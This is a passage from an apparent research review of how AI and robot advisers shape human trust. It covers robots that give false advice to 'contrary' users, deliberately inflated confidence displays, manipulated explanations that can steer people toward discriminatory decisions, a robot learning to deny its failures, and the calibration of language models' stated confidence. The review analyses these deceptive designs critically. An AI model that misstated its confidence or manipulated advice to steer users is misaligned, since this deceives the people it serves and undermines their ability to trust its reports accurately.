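With a contrary person, the team scores 110 points less per mission when the robot gives truthful advice than when it manipulates. That is more than the 100 points lost for an injury. The truthful robot in the table assumes that a distrustful person will ignore it, which is wrong here. Correcting that assumption would not reduce the loss, because the robot has only two recommendations to choose from and must give its true one, whatever it expects the person to do.

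If the robot could say more, it might persuade the person to rely on their own judgement instead of reversing its advice, and the team would then gain more than it does from manipulation. With the same truthful advice, a contrary person loses 878 points and a person who ignores it loses 711. Reversing the advice is therefore 167 points worse than ignoring it, and it is even worse than tossing a coin at every site, which would lose about 851. The number of points lost by being truthful also depends on the person's starting trust. When that was 0.67, the truthful robot scored only 3 points less than the manipulating one.

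Truthful advice leaves the person with higher trust, but not necessarily more accurate trust. The final trust levels imply that the manipulating robot's recommendations matched what was in the site about a quarter of the time, and the truthful robot's about three-quarters. Trust of 0.22 in the manipulating robot is therefore nearly right, while trust of 0.48 in the truthful one is far too low. A target of accurate trust would favour the manipulating robot unless trust were compared with the accuracy of the robot's scan, which doesn't change when the robot gives false advice.

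The false advice can deceive the person even when it leads them to the right action. Someone who hears "wear the gear" and doesn't wear it may correctly believe that the site is safe but wrongly believe that the robot judged it dangerous. At the starting level of trust, the person follows the false advice about a third of the time.

### Another reward or a rule

The bonus rewards higher trust as well as mission success, so the robot still gives false advice whenever that scores better overall. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, refine this approach by choosing the trust reward so that its total over a mission depends only on the trust level at the start and the end, apart from discounting. This lets designers cap how much mission reward the robot may give up to gain trust, but the cap does not limit false advice.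 In a simulation that again assumed a contrary person, a higher cap led to truthful advice at more levels of trust, and with the highest cap the robot was truthful in most cases.

The 2023 paper also outlines a reward for moving trust towards a chosen level, which is close to the goal of accurate user trust. In the paper's model, trust falls only when the robot's advice turns out wrong. If a person trusted the robot too much, the reward would encourage it to give wrong advice, much as Chen's robot lowered trust by dropping bottles.

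Rewarding trust can also distort advice to people who are not contrary, because people judge advice by how it turned out. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) simulated a very cautious robot advising an equally cautious person. Even so, the person's trust was generally low. The robot recommended protection against threats that usually weren't there, so its advice tended to look overcautious afterwards. A large enough reward for trust would push such a robot to recommend protection less often than its estimate of the danger justifies.

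A rule that the robot must recommend what it believes is best would forbid false advice at every site, including the last. It would also be simpler to apply, because the robot would need only its scan and a measure of how bad each outcome is, not a model of how the person reacts. The drawback is that the team would bear the full loss caused by a contrary person, however large.

### Whether people do the opposite

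The case for false advice depends on contrary people being common. Guo and colleagues support their model with a study of reverse psychology between people, not with data on robots. In the table, manipulation scores 110 points more than truthful advice with a contrary person and 98 points less with a person who ignores advice. If the robot cannot tell which kind of person it is advising, manipulation therefore beats truthful advice only when the chance of a contrary person is above about 47%.

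Contrary behaviour is hard to detect when there are only two options, because a person who ignores the advice may still choose the opposite of what it recommends. One solution is to record people's choices before they see any advice. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, 2022) did this with 596 people who estimated ages, predicted reoffending or predicted whether someone would want a second date. A contrary person should change their answer on learning that the machine agrees with it, but people did so in only about 1.5% of such cases.

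This is good evidence that contrary responses to machine advice are generally rare, but weaker evidence about people who strongly distrust the machine, because participants thought even the lowest-rated kind of decision aid was right about two-thirds of the time.

Bhat, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, provide evidence at lower levels of trust. Their participants searched 40 sites for threats, and a robotic system advised them whether to send in an armoured robot first. In one condition with 24 people, average trust was only 0.42. If people had followed the advice with that probability and otherwise done the opposite, they would have followed about 17 recommendations, but they followed 28. People would follow about that many if they used their own judgement whenever they distrusted the advice, and their judgement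 agreed with it half the time. A trust rating is not exactly a probability of following advice, and the average could hide a few people who did the opposite of advice they distrusted, but that behaviour does not fit the group as a whole well.

In the same experiment, an honest method raised average trust to 0.65. The system learned how each person weighed health against time and advised them accordingly. This method did not help in another experiment in which the system already had a good estimate of people's priorities.

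The earlier *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) replaced the contrary model with one in which distrustful people decide for themselves. The researchers write that this removes the manipulation problem, and so the need for a trust bonus, as long as the robot and the person have the same values. If the robot cares more about safety than the person does, it could still use minor sites to build trust, recommending risks there that it considers unwise so that the person will trust it at a site where it wants them to be careful.

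In other studies, people who distrust a robot can do something other than reverse its advice. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024), people supervised a simulated robot that picked objects off grocery shelves, and they could take over from it. Most participants were more likely to take over when their trust was low, especially on difficult tasks. The robot could also ask for help, and doing so on difficult tasks could increase trust. A policy that used estimated trust to decide when to ask performed better than one that ignored trust.

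In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), people were likewise more willing to let a robot work on its own when they trusted it. A long explanation was the best way to repair low trust, and denial was the best way to prevent a loss of trust after a failure. A robot rewarded for trust could therefore learn to deny its failures, even with people who are not contrary. A rule against deception would still allow the explanation if it were true.

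More recent work has not settled how common contrary people are. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026), people drove alongside a merging autonomous car in a simulator and rated their comfort, their trust and how well they could anticipate the car. These ratings would not show whether anyone did the opposite of what the car's behavior was meant to encourage.

A robot might try to identify contrary people before giving them false advice, but questionnaires are a poor way to do it. *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) reanalysed three studies in which a robot advised people about protective gear. A standard questionnaire on disposition to trust did not predict compliance in two of them. In the third, people who scored as more trusting followed the robot less. Whether people followed the first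 recommendation better predicted their later compliance, but one refusal cannot show whether someone is contrary or just disagrees.

Contrary people are rare, but the problem can still cause harm, because the robot gives false advice based on what it assumes about people, whether or not the assumption is true. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) built the contrary assumption, along with a shrinking trust bonus, into a drone that advised 45 people. They tested how well the drone could predict trust, not whether people behaved contrarily. They also found a group of "disbelievers" whose trust stayed low. A robot with the contrary assumption and no bonus would give these people false advice. If they simply ignore advice they distrust, false advice makes their results worse. In Guo and colleagues' simulation of this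 case, the loss was 98 points per mission.

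## Overstated confidence that made people's answers more accurate

Chen's robot arm and Guo's search robot gained from false signals only in simulation. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested a false signal on people in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants who saw advice with overstated confidence gave more accurate answers than those who saw the same advice with its original confidence.

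### The tasks and the advice

Each participant answered 32 two-choice questions. Depending on the task, they judged which of two periods a painting came from, which of two American cities a photograph showed, whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, or the income level of a person in census data. They answered by moving a pointer along a scale from certainty in one answer to certainty in the other, with uncertainty in the middle. A marker then showed the advice on the same scale, and they could move their pointer again. They never found out which answers were right.

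Vodrahalli and colleagues averaged the answers of an earlier group of people, who had worked without help, and used the result as a stand-in for AI advice. One survey question asked participants whether "the AI" or an average person would do better. The researchers told participants that the advice was about 80% accurate. The advice was also roughly calibrated, as its stated confidence differed from its success rate by an average of about 7 percentage points.

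The first round of data shows how people used the advice before anyone inflated it.

| Task | People alone | People after seeing the advice | Advice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 63.7% | 75.5% | 90.1% |
| Cities | 70.7% | 77.1% | 87.5% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 76.1% | 78.1% |
| Census | 70.1% | 73.6% | 78.1% |

People moved their pointer only about half the time. In every task, they would have done better by accepting all of the advice.

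### A function that raises stated confidence

Vodrahalli and colleagues used nearly 8,000 of these answers to train a two-stage model. One small neural network predicts whether a person will change their response, and another predicts by how much. Both use the person's confidence, the advice's confidence, whether the two agree, and personal details such as age and education. In the model, people are more likely to change their response when the advice is confident, and most likely when it is confidently wrong, because most people start with the right answer and wrong advice contradicts it.

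The researchers then looked for a better way to display the advice. Let A be the log-odds of the advice, which is zero when the advice favours neither answer, positive when it favours one and negative when it favours the other. The marker shows

1 / (1 + e^(−sign(A)(α|A| + β)))

Setting α = 1 and β = 0 leaves the advice unchanged. A larger α makes stated confidence rise faster with real confidence, and a larger β raises the minimum stated confidence. For example, with both set to 1, a real confidence of 60% is stated as 80%, 90% is stated as 96%, and the lowest stated confidence is 73%. The function never changes which answer the advice recommends, and it is the same for all users. The fitted β was large, so even advice that was close to a guess looked fairly firm.

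The researchers chose α and β to minimise the simulated user's log loss, a score that heavily penalises confident mistakes. They did not tell the software to overstate anything. When a question has only two answers, a user's confidence in the recommended answer is also their belief that the advice is right, so minimising log loss is close to the outcome target, which uses squared error instead.

A simplified version of the model shows how overstated confidence can make people more accurate. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time, knows it, and copies advice only when its stated confidence is more than 10 points above their own. The advice is right 78% of the time. If the marker shows 78%, the person keeps their own answers. If it shows 81%, they copy the advice, which raises their accuracy to 78% and lowers their log loss from 0.61 to 0.53. A marker at 99% would lead to the same answers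 but raise the log loss to 1.02, because the person would be far too sure of them.

In the full simulation, the inflated advice raised final accuracy by 0.7 points when the advice was 75% accurate, 1.9 points when it was 79% accurate, and 3.1 points when it was 85% accurate.

### Results with people

The researchers recruited 50 people in the United States for each task and randomly showed them either the original or the inflated advice. Accuracy and confidence improved in nearly all the tasks, with larger gains on art and cities, where the advice was best. They then tested the same function on 50 people in the United Kingdom for each of those two tasks. Inflation raised accuracy by 8.5 points on art and 1.7 points on cities. Accuracy improved significantly in the combined American and British data (p = 0.009).

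The size of the effect is uncertain because each version of a task had only about 25 people. In another American experiment on art, accuracy rose by 10.2 points with the original advice and 12.8 points with the inflated advice, a difference of 2.6 points. When the researchers adjusted for people's initial confidence, the difference grew to 9.5 points.

The rise in confidence is harder to interpret because the researchers counted confidence as positive when the person was right and negative when they were wrong, which rewards overconfidence in anyone who is usually right. On this measure, someone who is right 80% of the time scores 0.36 if they always report 80% confidence and 0.6 if they always report certainty. Participants' bonuses used the same formula, so they had a reason to exaggerate. A higher score therefore does not show that people judged more accurately how far to trust the advice.

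### Whether the advice had to be false

The further art experiment also tested two markers that each showed the same confidence on every question, one at the equivalent of 97.5% and the other at 75%. After the adjustment for starting confidence, accuracy rose by 29.1 points with the 97.5% marker, 26.5 points with the 75% marker, 28.5 points with the fitted function, and 19.0 points with the original advice.

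The advice on art was right about 90% of the time, so the 75% marker understated its average accuracy, yet still did better than the original advice. A marker fixed at 90% would fall between the two the researchers tested and would state the average accurately. It would hide which questions were doubtful, but a label could be added to explain this. The groups were small, so this is only weak evidence that honest advice could have produced much of the gain.

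The original advice may also have been underconfident on some tasks. Vodrahalli and colleagues measured its calibration across all four tasks together. On average, the advice leaned towards the right answer about as strongly in every task, although its accuracy ranged from 78% to 90%. It was therefore probably underconfident on art and cities, and some of the inflation there may have corrected this. If the later participants were also told to expect about 80% accuracy, they started out underestimating the advice on those tasks.

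### When overstatement makes answers worse

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, found the opposite effect. Their 126 participants decided which of three American cities a photograph showed, then saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence score, and could change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60% (underconfident), 70% (calibrated) or 80% (overconfident). People's accuracy rose by 11.9 points with the calibrated AI, 7.2 points with the overconfident one and 6.5 points with the underconfident one. Overconfidence led people to accept more wrong advice, and underconfidence led them to reject more correct advice.

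Both findings can be true because the AI's advantage over the people using it differed between the two studies. In Vodrahalli's art task, accepting all of the advice would have raised accuracy by 26 points, so almost anything that made people follow it more often was likely to help. In Li's task, people were right about 65% of the time without help, so accepting all of the advice would have raised accuracy by only about 5 points. The group with the calibrated AI gained more than twice that, which means they followed the advice selectively, and overstated confidence made people less selective.

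Vodrahalli and colleagues inflated confidence using a function fitted to data on how people respond, while Li and colleagues simply raised average confidence by 10 points. Overstatement therefore seems most useful when people neglect advice that is much better than their own judgement, and when designers know how people will react. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their advice was generally better than their participants' own judgement and that they tested no experts. Pushing people to agree with the system is riskier when they are specialists with information it lacks.

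### The case for helping people this way

Vodrahalli and colleagues concede that in their experiments "the AI can mislead the user", and say their methods are not yet suitable for practical use. Someone who sees a confidence of 80% when the real figure is 60% has a false belief about the advice, and the designers chose the false figure to change that person's answer. This fits Ward's definition of deception, even if the answer improves.

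They also call the modified advice a "nudge", which usually means a change in how a choice is presented that steers people but leaves them free to choose. Their participants could ignore the marker, but replacing 60% with 80% changes the information itself, while a typical nudge reframes it. Bullock, in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, gives the example of telling people that skipping self-examinations raises their cancer risk instead of telling them that doing self-examinations lowers it. Even ordinary nudges are controversial. Enoch writes in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* that everyone at least suspects them of offending against autonomy.

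Epistemic paternalism is paternalism that interferes with a person's inquiry to improve their beliefs. Alvin Goldman began the modern discussion in 1991. In a standard example, a judge keeps evidence of a defendant's past crimes from a jury because the jurors would probably give it too much weight. Jackson (2021), in *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?*, argues that interference comes in degrees, from telling people facts they didn't ask for, through selective presentation, to serious lying and brainwashing. The inflated confidence marker needs a stronger justification than Goldman's judge does, because it supplies something false while the judge withholds something true.

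Ahlstrom-Vij (2013) argues in *Epistemic Paternalism* that people know human reasoning is biased but overestimate their own, so they see why others need help but turn it down themselves. Interfering without their agreement may then be the only way to help. This describes Vodrahalli's participants fairly well, since they often kept their own answers when the advice was much more reliable. According to Jackson, Ahlstrom-Vij also requires the practical and moral reasons to be compatible with the epistemic ones. That condition is easy to meet in a painting quiz, where better answers earn a larger bonus. It would be harder to meet if the system's owner profited from the user's reliance.

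Bullock objects that anyone making this defence must explain why better beliefs are valuable. If they matter because they improve people's lives, the same reasoning would sometimes justify making beliefs worse, as when a doctor deceives a patient with a placebo. If accurate beliefs matter for their own sake, it is hard to see why that would justify interfering with a competent adult.

The inflated confidence figure is an example of this problem, because it improves users' beliefs about paintings by giving them false beliefs about the advice. Anyone who defends it by saying that users came for the right answers and don't care about the figure has replaced the goal of accurate trust with the goal of fewer mistakes.

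False beliefs can also affect later decisions. *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers* (2025) argues that interfering with one belief affects others, so a paternalist needs to know an unusual amount to be confident of doing good. A user who gets the impression from questions about painting that the system is nearly always sure might keep that impression when asking about a subject where its advice is poor. Stated confidence may also change people's confidence in their own judgement. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) investigates whether that confidence moves towards the AI's.

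### Whether users would consent

Inflating the stated confidence would not be paternalism on Jackson's definition if users agreed to it in advance. She adds that consulting people is not enough, because someone could ask them, hear them refuse and interfere anyway. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not report asking participants whether they would accept inflated figures.

Some people would probably accept a display that overstated the advice's confidence, just as some people set their watches fast to avoid being late. But a single function doesn't suit everyone. On the sarcasm task, the average participant was right 73% of the time and the advice was right 78% of the time, so some participants may well have been more accurate than the advice. They would have good reason to refuse a display that pushed them towards it.

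Ahlstrom-Vij's argument suggests that refusals prove little, because people overrate themselves. Taken that far, it would let a designer ignore any refusal, even a well-founded one. A better response is to correct the overconfidence directly. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) tested ways of helping people judge their own accuracy and found that feedback made their self-confidence more appropriate. The feedback took more time but didn't make the experience worse. A system could similarly show users their accuracy record next to its own and let them decide.

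Designers could also try to adjust users' self-confidence covertly, which would raise the same questions about consent as overstating the AI's confidence. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) estimates that raising low self-confidence could improve team performance by 51.6% in cases where it stops people from following wrong advice. The estimate assumes perfect control over people's self-confidence, which the paper calls unrealistic.

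Consent is also worth less if users cannot tell what they are getting. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) trained a model of how people respond to AI explanations. The explanations were scores meant to show how much each feature of a case contributed to the AI's recommendation. The researchers started with random scores and adjusted them until the model predicted that people would make the decision the researchers wanted. The scores still had to support the AI's recommendation overall, but did not have to reflect how the AI had reached it.

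When Li and Yin altered explanations to steer people toward correct decisions, people became more accurate at predicting income, predicting reoffending and detecting biased text. They did not improve at detecting toxic comments, where they were already right over 80% of the time. The same method made decisions less fair when Li and Yin used it to promote discrimination, for example between men and women in the income task. In both cases, people rated the altered explanations about as useful, transparent and trustworthy as standard ones, so someone who had agreed to helpful manipulation would have been unlikely to notice the harmful kind.

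### Whether it would work once disclosed

A user who knew the inflation formula could reverse it. With α and β both set to 1, they would read 80% as 60% and end up where honest advice would have left them. Disclosing the formula might do less damage if the inflation corrects a perceptual mistake, because people can know about an illusion and still see it.

Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test disclosure, but Li and colleagues came close to doing so with a second group of 126 people. Before ten practice questions, the researchers told these participants whether their AI was underconfident, calibrated or overconfident. They also gave them feedback on every practice question and on the AI's overall accuracy.

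| AI's average stated confidence | Advice adopted, without disclosure | Advice adopted, with disclosure | Accuracy gain, without disclosure | Accuracy gain, with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40.5% | 44.9% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% | 57.0% | 58.8% | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% | 69.6% | 46.1% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

Only 26% of people with the overconfident AI recognised its overconfidence without disclosure, compared with 74% with disclosure. After disclosure, people with the overconfident AI adopted less of its advice than people with the calibrated AI did, though both AIs were equally accurate. Their trust in the overconfident AI's predictions also fell, from 5.2 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale. They accepted less wrong advice but rejected more right advice, and their accuracy gain did not change significantly. People who were told that their AI was calibrated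 did just as well as those who were not told.

These results suggest that inflated confidence would fail the disclosure test, and that users who found out about it could end up trusting the system less than if it had been honest from the start. The evidence is indirect, because the overstatement in Li's study did not help people even when they were unaware of it. The warning may also have been too strong, since its example was an AI that claimed 90% confidence and was right 70% of the time, which is twice the real gap.

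Users might discover the inflation on their own. Vodrahalli's participants got no feedback, and the researchers assumed that people's behaviour stayed the same throughout. In regular use, people would see that advice marked 80% was right much less often than that. They might then discount the stated confidence, and continuing to optimise the system for accurate answers could inflate it further.

### Newer attempts to fit advice to people

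As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication of Vodrahalli's experiment. The closest follow-up, *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025), started with a calibrated model and adjusted its figures to allow for how people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. If people treat 90% as 80%, for example, the system should report 90% when its calibrated estimate is 80%.

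In one experiment, 150 people saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people acted as loan officers. Calibration alone made little difference to how closely their decisions followed the model's predictions. Adding the adjustment to the calibrated model made their decisions follow its predictions significantly more closely, but did not change how much they said they trusted the model.

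This adjustment is arguably more honest than Vodrahalli's because it aims to make people perceive the true probability, but it still shows them a number that differs from the system's actual estimate. Nizri and colleagues used the same curve for everyone, taken from an international survey, and people can misread honest figures in ways that a standard curve would miss. They also measured whether decisions followed the predictions, which doesn't show whether people made better decisions.

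Other researchers change the advice itself, or choose when to show it. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) models a person who considers AI advice only when unsure, and then follows it with probability

r = 1 − (rate of disagreement with the AI when the person is confident)

In this model, someone who disagrees with the AI on 20% of the cases they feel sure about follows its advice on 80% of the cases they feel unsure about. A system built around the model could earn trust honestly by being right where the person is right, but it would also have a reason to agree with the person's confident mistakes so that they would follow its advice elsewhere.

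A system can choose when to show advice without giving false figures. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) tests a learned policy for choosing which information to give people and measures its effect on their accuracy. The policy resembles Goldman's judge more than Vodrahalli's marker because it influences people by withholding information. The experiment included few cases of wrong advice, so it offers little evidence on whether such a policy protects people from following an AI's mistakes.

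## Honest confidence that users misread

Vodrahalli and colleagues deliberately inflated the confidence figures they showed people. Users can also trust a system too much when nobody has inflated its confidence on purpose. The system may mistakenly report 90% confidence on questions that it gets right 60% of the time. Or it may correctly report 60%, and the user may rely on it as if it had reported 80%.

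The non-deception rule can cover cases where a system states the wrong confidence. A system that says 90% so that people will rely on it, when its own estimate is 60%, breaks the rule. If it says 90% because that is its own estimate, it has made an honest mistake and needs a better estimate. A system with the goal of accurate trust would need the same improvement, because it would otherwise steer its user towards the wrong figure.

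A rule against deception does not prevent misreading. A system can say something true without trying to mislead anyone, and its user can still have a false belief about how reliable it is.

### What people believe about a model's answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues compared language models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2025.

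The researchers calculated each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it gives to possible next words. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability of the chosen letter relative to the other letters. For short trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to the word "true". They selected questions from across the range of confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them.

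The 301 participants did not see these probabilities. Each person read 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Of the participants, 122 saw the models' default explanations, and the other 179 saw explanations that varied in length and expressed confidence.

Steyvers and colleagues used two measures. Calibration error is the difference between average confidence and accuracy within each group of answers with similar confidence, averaged across the groups, so zero is perfect. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

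| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error: people, default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error: people, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| Discrimination: model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Discrimination: people, default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| Discrimination: people, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

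The calibration gap is the difference between people's calibration error and the model's. With default explanations, it was 0.16 for GPT-3.5 and 0.14 for PaLM 2, mostly because people overestimated how often the models were right. It was only 0.02 for GPT-4o mini, whose own confidence was somewhat too low, but people were still much worse than the model at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. In the multiple-choice experiments, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not significantly better judges.

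The default explanations asserted an answer and gave reasons for it but did not convey the models' doubts to participants, so this result is not yet evidence that people misread an accurate signal.

### Longer explanations and matched wording

The group of 179 provides clearer evidence of misreading. They saw a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. GPT-3.5's long explanations typically had 115 words and its short ones 34.

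People understood the phrases well enough to give lower ratings when the model's wording was less certain. But they also gave higher ratings to longer explanations, which did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination between the two was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. People apparently treated length as a sign of accuracy, although nothing in the model's output indicated that it was.

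Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models write overly convincing explanations. Companies train models on human preferences, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations. A model that has committed to an answer may also continue with whatever text best fits that answer.

The researchers then simulated a fix by matching each phrase to a range of the model's internal confidence. For GPT-3.5, "I am not sure" covered confidence up to 65%, "I am somewhat sure" covered 65% to 75%, and "I am sure" covered anything higher. They kept only the ratings from cases where the participant had happened to see the matching phrase. As the table shows, both measures improved for all three models. With GPT-4o mini, people's calibration error was lower than the model's.

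The size of the improvement is uncertain because the researchers chose the ranges that worked best on the same ratings they used to measure it. Averaged over all the ranges they tried for GPT-3.5, people's calibration error was 0.203, which is better than 0.264 but much worse than 0.150.

More accurate trust did not lead to more accurate answers, because people who knew when to doubt the model had nothing better to rely on. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also answered each question themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

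Hedging can also introduce errors. Asked about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they have the same velocity. When the researchers told it to explain why it was unsure, it suggested that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. In a shorter version, it switched to a wrong answer. A system can express doubt honestly without making up reasons for it.

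### Stated confidence in newer models

The models in this experiment are now old. Some newer models are much better calibrated, but results from later studies are mixed. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that most models in its June 2026 group were overconfident, by up to 29 percentage points. The leading models in the July group were nearly calibrated, and GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was 0.1 points above its accuracy. But *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested 15 models on 200 questions, found that newer models were not always better calibrated. Two of the 15 did better than its human tester.

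A model that always says it is 80% confident and is right 80% of the time is calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help anyone tell which answers are wrong. In a case study on guessing authors' ages, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that for five of six frontier models, stated confidence gave no useful indication of whether an answer was correct.

Hedges such as "probably" are no more dependable. Tao, Yeh and colleagues report in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) that most models, including GPT-5, hedge poorly by default. Telling GPT-5 mini to hedge when uncertain reduced its calibration error on one set of difficult questions from 0.48 to 0.34.

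A model could use hedges in its own way and still be informative, as long as it used them consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models. They estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how many of the new answers contradicted it. They then calculated the average internal confidence behind each hedge. For GPT-5, this average was off by 0.11 on new questions of the same kind, but by 0.26 on other kinds of task. A user who has learned how much confidence GPT-5's "likely" reflects in one kind of task could therefore misjudge it in another.

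A non-deception constraint requires a system's stated confidence to match its own estimate, even when that estimate doesn't match its accuracy. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found that 16 models largely failed to match their wording to their internal confidence, and that prompting could improve the match by up to 61%. Methods that align confidence with accuracy sometimes made this match worse.

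It is also unclear which internal measure counts as the system's own estimate. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) tested 23 small and medium-sized open models on multiple-choice questions. Word probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by hedges and then stated percentages. On questions without answer options, however, hedges were slightly better calibrated than word probabilities. Anyone enforcing the constraint would have to choose a measure before saying that a system had misreported its confidence.

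### How people read percentages and hedges

A correct percentage can mean different things to different people. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people about confidence figures in chatbots. Some took a figure to mean the chance the answer was right, and others the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

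In another experiment, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people one chatbot answer each about plant care, mechanics or medication. Among those who also saw a confidence signal, the average rating of the answer's accuracy was 3.77 out of 5 when the signal was high and 3.62 when it was low. Some signals were percentages, 85% for high confidence and 30% for low, but the type of signal made no significant difference. Someone who read 30% as the chance of being right should have expected the answer to be wrong, yet the average rating with low-confidence signals was above the middle of the scale.

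People could judge the answer itself as well as the confidence signal, so some had good reason to disregard a low one. The researchers also attached both high and low signals to right and wrong answers alike. The experiment therefore shows that confidence signals had little influence, but not how well people would use accurate ones.

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people use only a confidence figure to guess whether an AI was right about which colour of dots was most common. They estimated how people read the figures before getting any feedback:

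log-odds of perceived accuracy = 0.60 + 0.69 × log-odds of stated confidence

A person with these average values reads 90% as 89%, but 50% as 65% and 10% as 29%. They therefore over-trust the system mainly when it reports low confidence, which is when a user most needs to be careful.

Hedges can help users tell right moves from wrong ones when they appear in the right places. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people judged whether an AI had placed the correct puzzle piece. They rated right and wrong moves the same when the AI's messages were generic, but rated right moves 27.7 points higher on a 100-point scale when the messages were hedged. That difference was about the same as when they could see the board. In an exploratory "self-hedged" condition, the messages sounded about as unsure, but the difference was only 8.8 points, which suggests that those hedges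 did less to distinguish good moves from bad ones.

The meaning of a hedge also depends on the language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave bilingual people trivia questions with only the start of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's", and had them choose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. Japanese speakers were more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English.

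Japanese speakers hedge more in ordinary conversation, and GPT-4o did the same, using weak expressions in 59% of its Japanese answers. Readers may therefore be right to treat some of these hedges as politeness rather than uncertainty. But the same people also relied more on confidently worded answers in Japanese, and GPT-4o's confident answers were wrong more often in Japanese (15%) than in English (11%).

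Even speakers of the same language can disagree about how much confidence a phrase expresses. Terranova and colleagues asked seven to ten native speakers of each of seven languages for the lowest and highest chance of being right that an AI's wording suggested. For 25% of the Japanese phrases, the answers formed two groups that didn't overlap, compared with 14% in English and 1% in Chinese. One Japanese phrase meant roughly "I can't say for sure, but it may be A". Some people seem to have read its double hedge as almost no confidence, and others as moderate doubt. An AI wrote the phrases separately in each language, so some of the differences between languages may come from the phrases themselves.

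### Whether a predictable misreading is deception

Suppose a system estimates that it is 60% likely to be right and says "60%", although it can predict that this user will take that to mean about 80%. Under Ward's definition, whether this is deception depends on why the system chose the message.

If a system says "60%" because the figure is accurate, and would say the same to a user who understood it perfectly, it foresees the extra reliance from users who misread it but does not intend it, so it does not deceive. But if it could also say "I get four in ten of these wrong" and avoids that wording because people would trust it less, it intends the extra reliance. It then deceives with a true statement, as Mary did when she told John about Valentino's illness. Designers could test for this with simulated users who read every message correctly, because a system that was relying on the misreading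 would no longer have a reason to prefer "60%".

Intention is harder to judge when the wording comes from training. If human raters preferred long explanations because they made answers seem reliable, training may have produced such explanations without the system predicting anyone's reaction. Ward's definition is behavioural, so this could arguably still count as intended if training would have produced different wording for raters who ignored length.

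A system that foresees a user misreading its confidence, without intending it, may still have some duty to that user, especially if omission can count as deception. A designer who relies on a non-deception rule alone has to decide whether the system need only make an accurate statement, must also correct likely misreadings, or must use wording that the user will understand.

### Stopping at an accurate statement

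The simplest rule requires the system to state its own estimate accurately but lets it leave interpretation to the user. An auditor can check compliance by comparing the statement with the estimate, without knowing anything about the user. Everyone also gets the same message for the same level of confidence, so people have a chance to learn what each message means.

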